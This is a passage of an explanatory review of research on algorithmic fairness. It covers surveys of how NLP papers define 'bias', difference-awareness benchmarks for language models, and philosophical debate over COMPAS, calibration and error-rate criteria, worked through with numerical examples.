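The more serious objection is to the group criteria, which only compare groups and so miss anything that is equally bad for both. By ProPublica's counts, the COMPAS prediction was wrong for 36% of black defendants and 33% of white defendants. Someone who goes to jail because of a mistaken score has a complaint even if mistakes are equally common in both groups, and that is a harm that parity conditions don't measure. Green and Hu also noted that a judge passing sentence has several aims, including deterrence, rehabilitation and just punishment, while a risk score only helps with preventing further crimes by the same person. A court that starts using scores may give that aim more weight, which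 would change policy without any debate.

Green and Hu drew a similar lesson from the proofs that fairness criteria conflict. They argued that calling this the "impossibility of fairness" confuses three statistics with fairness itself, and may encourage people to think that all answers are equally good. They concluded that the field was unclear about which problems were its own. But they based their argument on a handful of well-known papers and did not count how many others stated a problem. Most existing counts come from research on language.

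### 146 papers on "bias"

*Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 146 papers on "bias" in natural language processing (NLP), the field behind chatbots and translation software. Barocas had earlier asked what problem fair machine learning was the solution to. The team searched the ACL Anthology, a large archive of NLP papers, for the keywords "bias" and "fairness" in work from before May 2020, and kept the papers about social bias. They followed citations to and from these papers, then checked leading conferences in machine learning and neighbouring fields and found no additional papers. All 146 papers were about written text, and more than a third dealt with word embeddings.

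Blodgett and colleagues read every paper and classified its motivation (the stated reason for the work) and its technique (what it measured or was meant to reduce). A paper could fall into several categories.

| Category | Motivation | Technique |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Allocative harm | 30 | 4 |
| Stereotyping | 50 | 58 |
| Other representational harm | 52 | 43 |
| Questionable correlations between a system's behaviour and a group's typical language | 47 | 42 |
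| Vague or unstated | 23 | 0 |
| Surveys and frameworks | 20 | 20 |

The 23 papers with vague or unstated motivations make up 16% of the total. Kaneko and Bollegala, for example, wrote that an NLP system should not discriminate against anyone on the basis of demographic attributes, but did not say what would count as discrimination by such a system. Blodgett and colleagues also found that 32% of the papers had no apparent normative concern, meaning no claim about what is good, bad or harmful. Many of these were about performance. Saunders and Byrne, for instance, observed that too many examples of some gendered forms in the training data cause translation errors, and that translations are better for sentences involving men.

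The biggest mismatch is in the row for allocative harm. Thirty papers, or 21%, cited harms of this kind, such as lost jobs, but only four had a technique for measuring or reducing them. Typically, a researcher measures stereotypes in word embeddings and justifies the work by mentioning that a company might build a CV filter on those embeddings. Often nobody checks whether such a filter would reject more women, or whether removing the stereotypes would help. Blodgett and colleagues argued that stereotyping is harmful in its own right, and did not ask these researchers to study hiring instead. A researcher who cites stereotyping as the harm has a motivation that matches the measurement.

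Researchers also used "racial bias" to mean different things. It could mean that embeddings place African American names closer to unpleasant words, that a program rates the emotion in a sentence differently when the name in it changes, or that a filter scores tweets in African American English as more offensive. The first two concern people mentioned in a text, while the third concerns people who write it.

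Some researchers did explain how the tweet filters could cause harm. High offensiveness scores might make readers think worse of African American English, lead platforms to remove more of its speakers' tweets, or force those speakers to change how they write. Researchers could count removals, but they would have to survey readers to learn about attitudes and ask speakers whether they had changed their writing. A gap in average scores is a reason to look into all three harms, but it doesn't show which of them is happening.

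Three years later, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ungless and colleagues (2023), in *This Prompt is Measuring &lt;MASK&gt;*, examined 90 bias tests for language models and reported a similar problem. Researchers often did not say clearly what a test measured, or used a test that did not match their stated aim.

### A second count

Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, reviewed a wider set of AI research, made up of 189 papers from the previous ten years in the ACL Anthology and three conferences (FAccT, NeurIPS and AAAI). They found no working definition of bias in 155 of the papers (82%).

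Of these 155 papers, 61 gave examples instead, such as a translation program that assumes a doctor is a man. The other 94 treated bias purely as a number. In one study of image search, gender bias is the difference between the numbers of pictures of each gender in the results, adjusted for scale. The formula contains no reason why an equal split would be right. Someone could argue that results for "nurse" should match the actual proportion of men in nursing. The better target depends on whether the worry is that the results give a false picture of the profession or that they discourage men from joining it.

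Many of the 155 papers appeared after Blodgett and colleagues' survey, but the exact number is unclear. Ghosh and Wilson write in their abstract that 94 of the 155 are from the past five years, but in their introduction they give 74 of 136. The 94 in the abstract may be a slip, since in the main text it is the number of papers with only a mathematical definition. By either count, more than half of the papers appeared after the survey. Ghosh and Wilson identified only three papers that defined bias with explicit reference to Blodgett and colleagues' advice.

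Convenience seems to have influenced which harms researchers studied. Gender featured in 151 of the 189 papers, and the most common explanation was that large datasets with gender labels already existed. Of those 151 papers, 138 treated gender as binary, often for the same reason.

### Does a missing definition mean a missing problem?

A paper can lack a definition and still make its problem fairly obvious. If a translation program makes doctors male in its output, most readers can see who might object and why. Saunders and Byrne's remark about better translations for sentences involving men also suggests a harm, although Blodgett and colleagues treated it as a concern about performance. But some of the definitions that Ghosh and Wilson accepted explain very little. Guan and colleagues defined bias as a tendency to favour some people "in ways that deviate from accepted standards", which leaves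 open what those standards are.

The share of papers without a definition falls from 82% to 32% if the 94 mathematical definitions count. In *On The Conceptualization and Societal Impact of Cross-Cultural Bias*, Bhandari (2025) reviewed 20 papers on cultural bias for a university course and judged that 75% defined bias concretely but only 45% gave clear normative reasoning. The sample is very small, but it suggests that papers can define bias without clearly explaining why it is wrong. Blodgett and colleagues' comparison of motivations with techniques is therefore better evidence than any count of definitions. They found that nearly all of the 30 papers that cited allocative harms measured something else.

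Neither of the two large reviews covers lending or bail in much detail. Blodgett and colleagues reviewed only work on written language. Ghosh and Wilson excluded work on building fairer systems unless it examined how existing systems are unfair, which probably ruled out much of the research on fairness criteria. Their keyword search left only 19 papers from FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, before they began screening by hand.

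Research on lending and bail may well state the harm more clearly, because the decision suggests one. A false positive in a bail case can put someone in jail, whereas building a word embedding involves no decision about anyone. But naming the harm is only part of stating the problem. ProPublica and Northpointe both knew that people's freedom was at stake but disagreed about what would make the scores unfair.

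There is less evidence from outside language research. *A Critical Review of Predominant Bias in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that several papers write about "bias" without clarifying which type they mean. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (2019) says that researchers often adopt racial categories with little attention to whether those categories suit the fairness assessment. These observations suggest that the imprecision extends beyond language research, but they don't show how widespread it is.

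### When equal treatment is the mistake

Ghosh and Wilson also objected to treating every bias as bad. A model that prioritizes older adults for flu vaccines is using age, and presumably should. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, built a set of tests around this kind of case. They use "difference awareness" to mean a language model's ability to treat groups differently when the situation calls for it. For example, the US military draft applies to men but not women, and a model that answers otherwise in the name of fairness is wrong.

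Wang and colleagues first reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and found that 32 rewarded treating groups alike. More than half of the benchmarks tested associations, such as by comparing how a model completes "The woman worked as" and "The man worked as". Benchmarks of this kind usually don't specify whether the answers should match the world as it is or as it should be, and the image search study had the same gap.

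They then wrote eight new benchmarks of 2,000 multiple-choice questions each. Four are descriptive, with answers that depend on facts such as employment statistics or US law, and four are normative, with answers that depend on values. Half the questions in each benchmark require distinguishing between two groups, and half require treating them the same. One legal question is about a clothing shop that forbids employees to wear anything on their heads. The shop may refuse to let a job applicant wear a baseball cap, but it must allow a hijab because US law requires employers to make reasonable accommodation for religious practice.

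Let A be the number of correct answers to the 1,000 questions that call for a distinction, and W the number of the other 1,000 questions on which the model wrongly singles out a group. The two scores are

difference awareness = A/1,000

contextual awareness = A/(A + W)

Difference awareness falls when the model misses real differences, and contextual awareness falls when it draws distinctions that it shouldn't. A model that got every real difference right, but also singled out a group in all the other questions, would score 1 on difference awareness and 0.5 on contextual awareness. A model that always chose equal treatment would score 0 on difference awareness, although it would get a perfect score on a test that rewards only equal treatment. Random guessing gives about 0.33 on both measures.

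Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Two of them, Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o, scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on well-known fairness tests but seldom scored above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness, but not better difference awareness. Telling a model to be unbiased usually made its difference awareness worse, even on factual questions. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would then answer that neither sex was, and a developer who regarded every difference between groups as bias would count this as progress.

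The normative benchmarks are easier to dispute. One includes a question whose expected answer is that there should be a greater effort to raise the number of Black Americans working as management analysts. An opponent of affirmative action would reject that answer, so a low score may reflect a different opinion rather than an inability to notice differences. Wang and colleagues accept that users may hold other values, and they advise against averaging the benchmarks together. A critic can see which value to argue with, but this is harder when a benchmark measures only the size of a gap.

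Newer models still have difficulty with these questions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, gave the normative questions to ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When GPT-5.6 Luna answered directly, its difference awareness ranged from 17% to 77% across the four benchmarks. Its scores rose to between 42% and 90% when Zhang and colleagues split the task into two steps, so that it first decided whether group membership was relevant and then answered.

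However, on the affirmative action questions, the model now classified group membership as relevant 97% of the time, when it was relevant in only half the cases. Its accuracy on these questions fell from 60% to 52%. When Zhang and colleagues supplied the correct decision for the first step, accuracy rose to 86%, so most of the difficulty on this benchmark was in recognising when a difference mattered. On the benchmarks about harmful assumptions and phrases, doing the same had little effect. The experiment limited each answer to a single token (a word or part of one), and the models might do better with room to reason.

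These scores also need some caution because they can vary with the prompt. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) reports that one small model, Llama 3.2 (3B), scored from 0.02 to 0.44 for difference awareness on the harmful phrases, depending on which of 22 combinations of prompts it received. *DART* (2026) describes a training method that raised accuracy on difference-awareness questions from 39% to 69%, but notes that no large independent benchmark exists beyond Wang and colleagues' own. This makes it hard to know how far such gains would carry over to other situations.

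### What practitioners could not use

People who check commercial systems for these harms have had related trouble with the tests that researchers publish. For *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 practitioners who evaluated systems built on language models, most of them at large technology companies or AI start-ups. In the interviews, held between June and August 2024, all 12 said they had rejected a publicly available dataset, metric or other tool because they doubted it was useful.

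Seven participants described tools whose designers had not clearly defined the concept they wanted to measure, or linked it to existing theory. Harvey and colleagues give the example of stereotypes, which can be negative, neutral or positive. A tool that is good at finding negative stereotypes may miss the others, and whether that is a fault depends on what its designers meant by a stereotype. Even when designers stated their aim, the test did not always suit it. One participant examined a dataset for measuring gender bias in hate-speech detection and found that the samples often just contained words about gender.

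All 12 had also rejected tools that were too general for their own systems. A practitioner checking a workplace assistant needs to know who it could harm and how, and a general list of racial stereotypes may be little help with that. Many of the 12 made their own tests instead. *Gaps Between Research and Practice When Measuring Representational Harms* (2024), an earlier short paper that appears to use the same interviews, gives slightly lower counts, with 11 of the 12 doubting that a tool measured what it should and 11 finding tools too general.

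These interviews can't show how common such problems are. Harvey and colleagues sent unsolicited emails to 73 practitioners and got one interview, and the people who agreed to talk were probably more likely to have had difficulties. Participants also mentioned obstacles unrelated to unclear aims, including data licences, security rules and a lack of time. Half were uncomfortable using public tests because a model might already have trained on the questions. Clearer definitions would not remove these obstacles, but they might help the participant who described getting a number and having to decide "when will this number become problematic?"

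## Does breaking a criterion show that someone was treated unfairly?

ProPublica assumed in its audit that equal false positive rates are necessary for fairness. A single example of a fair system with unequal rates would refute this, and several writers have tried to construct one.

### One threshold, two error rates

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, began with a decision rule that holds everyone to the same standard. Suppose that detaining a defendant before trial does harm of size c, and that preventing a crime is worth b. If the defendant would commit a crime with probability r, detention does at least as much good as harm when r × b is at least c, or

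r ≥ c/b

If preventing a crime is worth twice the cost of a detention, the court should detain everyone whose risk is 50% or more.

Suppose a court knows every defendant's true risk and applies this threshold to two groups of 100 people. In group C, 50 people have a risk of 60% and 50 have a risk of 20%. In group D, 20 people have a risk of 60% and 80 have a risk of 20%.

| | C: detained | C: released | D: detained | D: released |
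| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Would reoffend | 30 | 10 | 12 | 16 |
| Would not reoffend | 20 | 40 | 8 | 64 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 20 | 80 |

The court has used accurate information and a single standard. But among people who would not have reoffended, it detains 33% of those in group C (20 of 60) and only 11% of those in group D (8 of 72). Among reoffenders, it releases 25% of those in group C and 57% of those in group D. ProPublica found the same pattern for black and white defendants.

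A threshold is even-handed if it treats marginal people, those close to the threshold, the same way whichever group they belong to. An error rate also counts people far from the threshold, so it depends on how many high-risk and low-risk people each group contains. Two groups with different mixes of risk will usually have different error rates under the same threshold. This is the problem of infra-marginality, which Ian Ayres first discussed in 2002.

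Unless it detained everybody or nobody, this court could equalise the false positive rates only by giving up its common standard. It could detain 20 more people from group D, each with only a 20% risk of reoffending, and 16 of them would not have reoffended. Or it could release about 33 of the 50 people it detains from group C, and about 20 of those released would then commit a crime. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that the victims of violent crime usually know the offender, so much of the harm would fall on group C's community.

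The rule assumes that a mistake does the same harm whoever suffers it. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that detaining black defendants might do more social harm than detaining white ones, which could justify separate thresholds. The example also assumes that the court knows the true risks, which no court does. It therefore shows that a gap like the one ProPublica found can arise without mistreatment, but not that the gap in Broward County arose that way.

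### Coins in two rooms

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, constructed a case in which nearly every criterion fails even though the base rates are equal. Unequal errors like those between groups C and D can therefore arise without unequal base rates, although these two groups' base rates do differ (40% and 28%).

Each person in a population gets a random coin and is randomly assigned to room A or room B. The coins are biased, and each is labeled with its exact chance of landing heads. The task is to predict whose coin will land heads. Hedden's algorithm uses the number on the label as the person's risk score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. It ignores the room, and no other method could be expected to predict as well.

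Room A contains 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 people with coins labelled 0.125. Room B contains 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. Suppose the coins land heads exactly as often as labelled. Room A then has 9 heads among the first 12 people and 1 among the other 8, while room B has 6 among the first 10 and 4 among the other 10. Both rooms therefore have 10 heads among 20 people, a base rate of 50%.

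| Measure | Room A | Room B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False positive rate | 3 ÷ 10 = 30% | 4 ÷ 10 = 40% |
| False negative rate | 1 ÷ 10 = 10% | 4 ÷ 10 = 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 9 ÷ 12 = 75% | 6 ÷ 10 = 60% |
| Negative predictive value | 7 ÷ 8 = 87.5% | 6 ÷ 10 = 60% |
| False positive rate ÷ false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
| Share of all predictions that are wrong | 4 ÷ 20 = 20% | 8 ÷ 20 = 40% |
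| Selection rate | 12 ÷ 20 = 60% | 10 ÷ 20 = 50% |
| Predicted heads ÷ actual heads | 1.2 | 1 |
| Average score of people whose coin lands heads | 0.6875 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people whose coin lands tails | 0.3125 | 0.48 |

The ten rows show ten of the eleven statistical criteria that Hedden examined, and the algorithm breaks all ten. It satisfies the eleventh, calibration within groups, because a label gives the coin's true chance in either room. The ten failures are again caused by the mix of risks. Most of the coins in room A are fairly easy to call, while all of those in room B have a chance close to 0.5. The impossibility proofs can't explain these failures, because they apply only when base rates differ, and here the base rates are equal.

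Hedden concludes that none of the ten criteria is a necessary condition of fairness. Breaking one isn't even a minor unfairness that something else might outweigh, because the coin algorithm seems perfectly fair. This conclusion applies only to predictions, and people can use a fair prediction unfairly. It also applies only to unfairness to individuals because of their group, not to unfairness to the group itself, if there is such a thing. Hedden finds it plausible that calibration is necessary for fairness but does not claim to have proved it, and doubts that it is sufficient. The argument leaves open whether breaking any of the ten criteria might be evidence of unfairness.

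Random sorting can produce such different rooms with only twenty people in each. With thousands of people, both rooms would have nearly the same mix of coins, and all ten criteria would nearly hold. A large gap between two large groups therefore suggests a cause other than chance. Either the algorithm handles the groups differently, or something has given them different risks. Hedden accepts that race, unlike a room, affects people's circumstances and behaviour.

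### Who faces the false positive rate?

In *Fairness in Machine Learning: Against False Positive Rate Equality as a Measure of Fairness*, the philosopher Robert Long (2020) argues against the best-known of these criteria, equal false positive rates. He questions the common assumption that this criterion and calibration both capture something important, so that giving up either one is a loss. A defendant who would not have reoffended can complain that the court made a mistake, but Long denies that the false positive rate shows such people were "subjected to a higher risk in virtue of their group membership" (quoted in Hu 2024, *Does calibration mean what they say it means*).

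The false positive rate in group C is one in three, but nobody in the group has a one in three chance of wrongful detention. The court always detains people whose risk is 60% and always releases people whose risk is 20%, whether they belong to group C or group D. Equalising the two groups' false positive rates would not equalise individual people's chances of wrongful detention.

This is a sound answer to a defendant who claims to have faced a greater danger because of race, but it does not answer the complaint about harm to whole communities. The court has still jailed 20 people from one group who would not have reoffended, and only 8 such people from another group of the same size.

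That complaint does not apply when a positive prediction brings a benefit. In a case that Fleisher borrows from Clinton Castro, a court offers free anger management counselling to defendants predicted to be at high risk of violence. The false positive rate is higher for men, but no one seems to have a grievance.

### Are predictions about people different?

In *People are not coins*, Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) accept that Hedden's algorithm is fair but argue that this shows little about machine learning. They compare Hedden's argument to one about whales. If one kind of whale can be red and healthy, then whales in general don't need to be blue to be healthy, but another kind may still need to be.

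Their two kinds of prediction differ in where the probability comes from. People can estimate a coin's chance of landing heads by tossing that coin a thousand times, but they can't release the same defendant a thousand times, so the developers of COMPAS had to use data about other defendants. Viganò and colleagues think this difference matters morally because people have a claim to be treated as individuals. They imagine a car insurer that could base a driver's premium on the driver's own record, or could make the driver pay for the accidents of other people of the same age and sex.

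Viganò and colleagues don't regard this wrong as absolute. An emergency doctor may use statistics about a patient's race if that improves the patient's chance of survival. But they think predictions from other people's data need a justification, and that the benefits may justify them only if the harm from mistakes is proportionate across groups. Equal error rates could then be necessary for fairness in this kind of prediction, even though they aren't necessary in the coin example.

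The "could" matters because Viganò and colleagues do not argue that any particular criterion is necessary. In a short summary of the paper, also titled *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) says that they dispute the relevance of Hedden's argument for people who build these systems, but do not dispute its correctness.

Fleisher replies by changing the example so that all the coins from one factory run have the same bias, and the labels come from the past behaviour of other coins in the run. The predictions now depend on data about other cases, and society could use them to distribute a scarce resource that it has decided to allocate by lottery. The error rates would still differ between the rooms, but nothing would seem unfair. This reply is not fully convincing, since a coin has no claim to be treated as an individual.

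Hedden's paper contains a version that is harder to answer. It applies to any calibrated algorithm that predicts real behaviour, such as defaulting on a loan. If the people it has scored are randomly split between two rooms, the error rates may differ between the rooms, even if the algorithm learned from other people's data. The borrowers may have a complaint about that use of data, but it applies equally in both rooms, and the gap in error rates doesn't give them another. If a gap between racial groups is different, the reason must be the role of race in society.

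### Does a fair score have to be calibrated?

The coin case doesn't rule out calibration as a requirement of fairness. Hedden thinks it may be one, because a judge who relies on a miscalibrated score ends up treating people differently because of their group.

COMPAS scores are miscalibrated by sex. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that in Broward County, fewer than 50% of women with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men. A woman with a 7 was about as likely to reoffend as a man with a 5. A court that relied on the score would detain some women while releasing men who posed a greater risk. Wisconsin uses separate risk assessment tools for women to avoid this problem. In this case, the failure of calibration seems to show unfair treatment. The remedy is to take sex into account, so blindness to a protected trait can't be necessary for fairness.

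Loi and Heitz (2021), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, argued that calibration is necessary for some uses of a score but not for others. They borrow a definition of discrimination from the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, which in most cases requires that a practice leave one group worse off than another. In their first example, Ann and Bob use a service that estimates how likely they are to enjoy a film. Watching a film they like is worth 1, watching one they dislike is worth −1, and not watching is worth 0. A film they would enjoy with probability p is therefore worth

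p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

They should watch it if p is above one half. If all probabilities are equally common, this rule earns an average of 0.25 per film offered. Suppose the service gives women the true probabilities but gives men inaccurate ones. Men will watch some films they should have skipped and skip some they should have watched, so they end up worse off. Equal error rates would not protect them. Men and women might make equally many mistakes, but if men mistakenly watch films they have a 10% chance of liking and women mistakenly watch films they have a 40% chance of liking, a man loses an average of 0.8 per mistake and a woman only 0.2.

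In the second example, a judge decides on parole using a rating of "high" or "low" risk. The thresholds for these ratings differ for men and women to make the error rates equal, so a "high" rating indicates a different probability for each sex. The only harm to prisoners that Loi and Heitz count is being kept in prison when they would not have reoffended. Because this happens equally often to men and women who would not reoffend, they conclude that neither sex is worse off and that the uncalibrated rating does not discriminate.

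That last step needs a correction, because Loi and Heitz also assume that the base rates differ, and equal false positive rates then do not produce equal harm across all men and all women. With a false positive rate of 20% and base rates of 50% and 20%, 10% of one group and 16% of the other are harmed. The contrast between the two examples still seems sound. Ann and Bob use their scores to make choices for themselves, so a misleading score harms them directly, whereas what matters to a prisoner is the decision.

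Fleisher offers a case in which nobody seems worse off. A city must decide which houses to treat for lead paint, which is more common in the homes of black residents. Treatment is cheap and lead poisoning is terrible, so the city's system gives every house the maximum score of 10. A 10 then indicates a higher probability of lead for black homeowners than for white ones, which breaks calibration, but no one has a reasonable complaint. Hedden could answer that this score is a decision to treat every house, not a prediction about any of them. That answer is less convincing for Fleisher's other case, a university that deliberately scores black applicants above their predicted chance of graduating to redress past injustice. Opponents of affirmative action will not accept that this is fair. Lippert-Rasmussen similarly points out in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* that people do not usually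 think a lack of calibration in ordinary hiring entails unfair bias.

The philosopher Benjamin Eva has a more technical counterexample, which Hu describes. An insurer scores young and old drivers using their credit records. Among drivers with a score of 5%, the true risk is 3.75% for the young and 2.5% for the old, so the score overstates risk more for old drivers. Among drivers with a score of 10%, the young are disadvantaged relative to the old. Eva argues that the two errors offset each other, so the insurer favours neither age group overall. Hu replies that an old driver with good credit still pays too much while someone else pays too little. That seems right, and it makes the example a weak argument against calibration.

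Eva proposes base rate tracking, which requires the difference between two groups' average scores to equal the difference between their base rates. The idea is that any difference in how an algorithm treats two groups needs a matching difference in how they behave. Hedden's coins pass this test, since the average score and the base rate are both 0.5 in each room. Any score that is calibrated in the strict sense also passes, since its average in each group equals that group's base rate. The lead paint system fails because all its scores are the same while the base rates differ. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, propose another condition, Spanning, which is weaker than calibration and can hold together with error-rate parity in nontrivial cases.

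Hu mainly argues against the usual reason for wanting calibration, which is that it makes a score mean the same thing for everyone. People belong to many groups at once, and an imperfect score that is calibrated for some of these groups will be miscalibrated for others. Hu imagines eight groups of equal size, all made up of people with a score of 8. The table shows the probability of the outcome in each group.

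| | Men | Women |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |

Every row averages 80%, so the score is calibrated by race, by age and by the two together. The columns average 92.5% and 67.5%, so it is not calibrated by sex. Emily is white, 20 years old and female. Her score of 8 indicates a probability of 80% if the judge thinks of her as white, 67.5% if the judge thinks of her as a woman, and 70% if the judge uses all three facts. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing between these figures the reference class problem. Calibration by race does not show that race is the right class to use for Emily, and Hu calls it a fallacy to infer from calibration by race that her 8 means the same as a black man's 8. Calibration within every possible group would remove the difficulty, but only a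 perfect predictor could achieve it, because the people an imperfect predictor gets wrong are themselves a possible group.

The coin case doesn't have this problem because each coin's label gives its true chance, so no further fact about its owner could change the estimate, but defendants have no such labels.

Hu's argument undermines the promise that a judge can learn from a calibrated score what to believe about a particular person. It does less damage to the more modest use of calibration to detect errors about groups, which Hu leaves room for. In the table, the score's miscalibration by sex shows that it leaves out a fact that would lower the estimate for women from 80% to 67.5%. A court relying on the score would overestimate the risk of women as a group, as the Broward County figures suggest COMPAS did.

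### Criteria as evidence

Deborah Hellman suggested in 2020 that the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate could be a sign of unfairness without being a condition of fairness. If a court is quick to detain members of one group and slow to detain members of another, it may be giving less weight to the first group's liberty, and the ratio may show this.

When the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate differs between groups, that is a good reason to check whether their thresholds differ, but the ratios can easily differ even when the thresholds are the same. In groups C and D, the ratios are 1.3 and 0.2, although the court weighed the two kinds of mistake the same way for everyone. ProPublica's figures give ratios of 1.6 for black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants, and its analysis used the same cut-off for both.

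Fleisher extends this approach to all the statistical criteria. Breaking a criterion can be evidence that a system is unfair, and meeting one can be evidence that it is fair, but the criteria are not part of what fairness is. The counterexamples therefore do not make the criteria useless. Fleisher compares them to fingerprints on a murder weapon. The murderer may have worn gloves, or the fingerprints may belong to an innocent person whose knife was stolen, but a detective would be foolish to ignore fingerprints.

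Whether a gap counts as evidence depends on two kinds of background knowledge. The first is moral, and concerns what people are owed in the situation. The second is factual, and concerns how the system works and what causes the outcomes. Together they should give an evaluator some idea of what a fair system's results would look like, and the evaluator can then compare the actual results with that expectation. Fleisher assumes that the support a finding gives to a hypothesis depends on how probable the hypothesis makes the finding. On a common way of spelling this out, a gap is evidence of unfairness only if

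P(gap | the system is unfair) > P(gap | the system is fair)

This suggests an answer to the practitioner who wondered when a number becomes problematic. No gap is large enough to be a problem in every system, and even a small gap may be worrying if a fair system would produce none.

Fleisher's example is a credit score that consumers use to judge whether they can afford a loan. A fair score should be equally informative for black and white users, so a failure of calibration would be evidence of bias. But if repayment rates differ between the groups, a fair score should also produce unequal false positive rates. Anyone who knows this should not treat the unequal rates as evidence of unfairness. Philosophers call a fact that breaks the connection between evidence and a conclusion in this way an undercutting defeater.

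Contextualists would say instead, much as Loi and Heitz do, that each criterion is necessary for fairness in some situations but not others. Fleisher objects that a small change of detail can produce a counterexample within the same situation. Suppose a school gives money to pupils who might otherwise drop out. Unequal error rates between black and white pupils would normally be worrying, because black pupils might be missing out on help. But if the school is directing extra money to black pupils to redress past wrongs, the same gap may be entirely fair. A contextualist can reply that the school's aim is part of the context. But then nobody can tell which criterion applies until they know nearly everything about the case, and by that point the two views would lead to much the same practical advice.

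COMPAS is a harder test for the evidence account. Fleisher judges that the unequal false positive rates are strong evidence of unfairness because the decision affects who goes to jail unnecessarily. In Fleisher's view, this outweighs any evidence of fairness that calibration provides. Fleisher argues that the rates for black and white defendants would be roughly equal in a fair criminal justice system.

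This is difficult to reconcile with the credit example, where knowing that the base rates differed removed the evidence. The base rates in Broward County also differed, at 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. The false positive rate for black defendants was 1.9 times the rate for white defendants, and Chouldechova's identity splits this ratio into three factors that multiply together: 1.6 from the difference in base rates, 1.4 from the larger share of black reoffenders who had higher scores, and 0.85 from the slightly better predictive value for black defendants. A single threshold also tends to produce the second factor when one group contains more high-risk people, as it did in groups C and D. Someone who already knew the base rates, and knew that the scores were roughly calibrated by race, should have expected a gap of this kind, so for them it adds little evidence about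 how COMPAS handles race.

The gap that ProPublica found may still be evidence of unfairness in the system around COMPAS. Fleisher, whose account includes the fairness of the wider social system, attributes the difference in rearrest rates to unequal economic opportunities, biased arrests or probably both. Hedden would place such unfairness outside the algorithm, while Fleisher thinks it is a mistake to judge an algorithm separately from the society that uses it. On either view, the gap supports a charge of injustice only when combined with an explanation of why the rearrest rates differ, which ProPublica's table of errors does not contain.

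## Does meeting a criterion make decisions fairer?

An auditor who finds that a model violates a fairness criterion can treat the violation as a clue and investigate further, but a developer who trains a model to meet a criterion usually stops once the model meets it. It therefore matters whether a model can meet the criterion and still treat people unfairly, and whether forcing a model to meet it helps anyone.

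### A calibrated lender that discriminates

Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine a bank that wants to avoid lending to Black applicants but also wants its scores to pass a calibration test. The bank scores people by neighbourhood and ignores everything else it knows about them. This is close to redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods.

They describe the case without figures, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose a bad loan costs the bank six times what a good loan earns, so the bank breaks even when the risk of default is one in seven, or about 14%. Reliable applicants default 5% of the time and unreliable ones 30% of the time, whatever their race, and the bank has enough information to tell the two kinds apart. In the north of the city 80% of applicants are reliable, compared with 40% in the south. Most white applicants live in the north and most Black applicants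 in the south.

| | White, north | White, south | Black, north | Black, south |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reliable | 640 | 80 | 160 | 320 |
| Unreliable | 160 | 120 | 40 | 480 |
| Score (predicted risk of default) | 10% | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| Would default if given a loan | 80 of 800 | 40 of 200 | 20 of 200 | 160 of 800 |

The scores are perfectly calibrated by race. The bank lends to everyone in the north and nobody in the south, so it turns away 320 of the 480 reliable Black applicants (67%) and 80 of the 720 reliable white applicants (11%).

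This reduces the bank's profit. If a good loan earns 1 and a default loses 6, lending to the north earns 900 − 6 × 100 = 300, while lending to all 1,200 reliable applicants would earn 1,140 − 6 × 60 = 780. Economists call giving up profit to avoid dealing with a group taste-based discrimination. An investigator could look for the missing profit, but only with access to the information that the bank ignored.

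Carelessness can have the same effect as malice. Corbett-Davies and Goel estimated Americans' risk of diabetes from age, body mass index and race, then repeated the estimates with imprecise measurements for Asian patients. The new scores bunched around the group's average, and the share of Asian patients above the threshold for a blood test rose from 81% to 97%. Many more of them would have had an unnecessary test, even though the scores were still calibrated.

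The bank would fail a test of equal opportunity, because among people who would repay, it lends to 82% of white applicants and 22% of Black applicants. But an honest bank that lent to every reliable applicant would also fail, with rates of 78% and 56%, because of the infra-marginality problem. A dishonest bank could easily pass a test of statistical parity by lending to its 720 reliable white applicants and to 720 Black applicants chosen at random. A reliable Black applicant would then have a 28% chance of being refused, while a reliable white applicant would have none.

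### Policies that nobody would choose

A dishonest bank can satisfy some fairness criteria. In a 2023 version of their paper, Corbett-Davies, Goel and three new co-authors proved a theorem that makes it doubtful that several of these criteria would improve even a system designed in good faith.

Their main example is a college that can admit only some of its applicants. Members of the admissions committee want a well-prepared class and more students from a marginalised group, but they disagree about how much of one to give up for the other. The theorem assumes that they agree on two things. They agree which applicants would be worth admitting if there were room for everyone, and they agree how to rank any two applicants from the same group. If u and u′ are the values that two members place on an applicant, then u(x) and u′(x) always have the same sign, and for applicants x₁ and x₂ from the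 same group

u(x₁) > u(x₂) exactly when u′(x₁) > u′(x₂)

The theorem also assumes that each group has some applicants worth admitting and that these values are spread smoothly, without large numbers of ties.

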